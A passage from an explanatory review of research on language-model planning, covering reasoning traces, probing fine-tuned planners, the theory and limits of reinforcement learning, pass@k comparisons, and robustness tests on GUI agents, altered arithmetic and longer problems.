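Nobody has established why irrelevant records help. As more of the records were shuffled, accuracy fell and then rose. A consistent pattern may therefore matter more than a correct one, as the group's position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) suggests. Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that the extra text works like a helpful addition to the prompt. It may also teach the model something general about grids and coordinates.

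The experiment is better evidence about reasoning text than about planning. The model solved 83% of new mazes after writing the search record of a different maze. That record doesn't contain the route, so the model must have got it from the maze itself. It may have done some kind of search internally or learned features that tend to mark the right route. Its scores of 11.7% and 0.2% on the two kinds of cave suggest that whatever it learned worked mainly in mazes without loops.

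Valmeekam and colleagues don't claim that reasoning text is always meaningless. It can strongly affect a larger model's actions. Okcu and colleagues showed that one added sentence changed gpt-oss-20b's move. But a developer who pays for carefully checked reasoning can't assume that the plans improve because the reasoning is correct. Training another copy of the model on shuffled reasoning would test whether they do.

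### What a fine-tuned planner represents

Researchers can also look for planning in a model's internal activity. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on block stacking and a simple air-freight problem. They asked whether a model that learns to write plans also acquires a "world model", meaning a representation of the current state and the actions it allows. Half of the models also learned to write out the state after each action, while the other half saw only the start, the goal and a list of valid actions.

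These models reached the goal in about 99% of new problems of the same size. Emami and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers like those Okcu and colleagues used, on the models' activity partway through a plan. The probes separated valid next actions from invalid ones almost perfectly. They could also detect whether the robot arm was empty, but they were poor at detecting which block was on which, the part of the state that matters most for stacking blocks. The models therefore kept track of part of the state without being directly trained to.

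The training plans came from random legal moves, random moves that never returned to an earlier state, or a conventional planner. The table compares the resulting models on block stacking. The second column shows how often a model gave every valid next action a higher probability than every invalid one.

| Source of training plans | Valid actions ranked first | Goal reached, 3–5 blocks | Goal reached, 6 blocks | Goal reached, 8 blocks | Goal reached, 10 blocks |
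|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 80% | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random moves, no repeated states | 36% | 99% | 53% | 6% | 0% |
| Planner | 9% | 100% | 59% | 14% | 6% |

The model that was best at ranking valid actions never reached the goal in problems with six or more blocks, although 72% of its six-block plans contained only valid actions. Its training plans had at most five actions, which probably hurt its performance on longer problems. As in Huang and colleagues' experiments, a model could follow the rules without reaching the goal. The ranking test also penalizes a good planner, which should give a low probability to a valid action that leads away from the goal.

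The near-perfect scores on small problems do little to rule out lookup. Problems with three, four or five blocks have 1,013 possible arrangements in total, counting those in which the arm holds a block. The full collection of random-move plans had 1,013 different goals, so it included every possible one. Ten blocks allow about 105 million arrangements, and no model can have been trained on more than a tiny fraction of them.

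The probes for valid actions still worked well on problems with six to ten blocks, where most plans failed. The models had information about which actions were valid, but either didn't use it or needed something more. Emami and colleagues didn't test whether the representations influence the plans, which would require changing a representation and seeing whether the plan changed too.

### Why rewards can find routes that examples leave out

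Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, offer a theory of why RL sometimes escapes the shortcuts that imitation learns. They treat planning as finding a path through a network of states. Suppose a model picks its next step using only its current position and its target. They prove that imitation then drives it to reproduce the frequencies in its training examples:

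P(next step) = N(target, current, next) / N(target, current)

N is the number of times each combination occurs in the examples. Suppose the examples contain the routes garage–depot–clinic and depot–clinic–laboratory. A person could combine them to get from the garage to the laboratory. But no example has a van at the garage with the laboratory as its target, so both counts are zero and the loss is the same whatever the model does in that case. This result is close to a mathematical version of Kambhampati's memory lookup, though for a very simple model.

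When the reward is 1 for a correct route and 0 otherwise, basic RL is equivalent to training the model to imitate its own correct attempts. Its advantage is that the model keeps producing new correct attempts. If a practice problem asks for a route from the garage to the laboratory and the model happens to find one through the depot, that route becomes training data. This advantage depends on exploration, so RL can't help much where the model never explores. That fits the finding that Belcamino and colleagues' model failed in unseen domains even after RL, since it had practiced only in familiar ones.

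The same process also reduces the variety of routes the model produces. If two routes both work and the model happens to use one slightly more often, training reinforces that one more. Wang and colleagues prove that variety keeps falling on average even after the model answers every training problem correctly. In their experiments, the model ended up with a single route for each pair of places, which would leave it no alternative if a road closed. Further training also made it worse on new pairs.

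Penalising distance from the original model, as the βD term in GRPO does, preserves variety but limits accuracy, because it holds back good steps that the original model rarely took. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each step, kept its variety and did better on new pairs than basic RL. But it needed a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for each impossible move. Its accuracy fell almost to zero when it received only one reward for the whole route. All these experiments used a one-layer model on small networks, so they show how the mechanism works but not how strong it is in a large model.

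### Does RL add ability or bring it out?

If RL mostly reinforces a model's own successes, it may only make the model do more often what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and RL raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average score on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But given 128 attempts at the harder problem, the original model has a 92% chance of solving it at least once (1 − 0.98¹²⁸), while the trained model never does.

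Yue and colleagues found that models did better on the first attempt after RL in mathematics, coding and problems with images, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read an original model's solutions to the 25 hardest school mathematics questions it had solved, and for 24 of them found at least one solution with sound reasoning. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, let models solve problems that had been out of reach.

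Yue and colleagues suggested that practice over many turns in an environment might do more than RL on single answers. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested this with agents that search for documents, varying the number of attempts and turns. When tasks combined several tool uses, RL let agents complete ones that the original model couldn't, and most of the improvement came from better reasoning rather than better retrieval. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL can also extend a model's reasoning if the training problems come in a suitable order. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proposes a modified reward to counter the loss of variety.

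For long tasks, the dispute matters less than it seems to, because making existing skills more reliable amounts to a new ability. By the horizon formula, an agent that gets 90% of steps right completes a 69-step task about once in 1,400 attempts. If RL raises its per-step accuracy to 99%, it succeeds about half the time. A test that allows several thousand attempts would show almost no gain from RL, since both agents would probably succeed at least once, but someone booking a trip can't make 1,400 bookings and keep the best one. At 200 steps, the original agent would need more than a billion attempts for each success.

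The finding does matter when the original model never succeeds, because RL then has no successes to reinforce. A developer would first need either examples from elsewhere, easier versions of the task, or partial rewards. This is a good reason to combine imitation with RL, as many developers do.

### When screens, rules or lengths change

Tests that change one thing at a time show where performance breaks, but they don't settle whether to call the process planning. In *Agent-ScanKit*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open models that operate phones and computers by looking at the screen. In one test, they covered or erased the button that the agent was supposed to press. An agent that reads the screen should change its choice, while one that has memorised where such buttons usually are may still press the same place. They concluded that memorisation often outweighed reasoning. Many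 of the agents got over 80% of steps right on familiar tests but did much worse on longer tasks and other platforms. Pressing where a button usually is can work, but it fails when a company redesigns its app and moves the button.

*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules of arithmetic, for example by making a plus sign mean multiplication. When the prompt stated the new rule, GPT-5 got 83.7% of answers right with no examples and 96.4% with 512. When it had to infer the rule, it got 73.3% right from 8 examples and 87.2% from 512. Ordinary arithmetic would have given the right answer about 20% of the time by coincidence. GPT-5 could therefore usually follow a rule that contradicted almost all the arithmetic in its training, especially when the prompt stated the rule.

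Narrow training made it harder for models to infer an altered rule from examples. With 64 examples, Qwen2.5-7B inferred the rule well enough to score 34.7%, but the version tuned for mathematics scored 20.4%, about what it would get by applying ordinary arithmetic. Fine-tuning on the altered problems improved scores modestly on similar changes and hardly at all on most others. These problems test arithmetic rather than planning, but the results resemble the failure of fine-tuned planners in new domains, which is another reason to vary the rules in planning data.

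Longer problems remain a separate weakness. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a maze model on search records of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range but only 16.2% of those that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. If its accuracy per token had stayed the same, it would have solved nearly 50% of the longer mazes, according to the horizon formula. Each step was therefore harder in the longer mazes, as it was in longer plans for Huang and colleagues' model.
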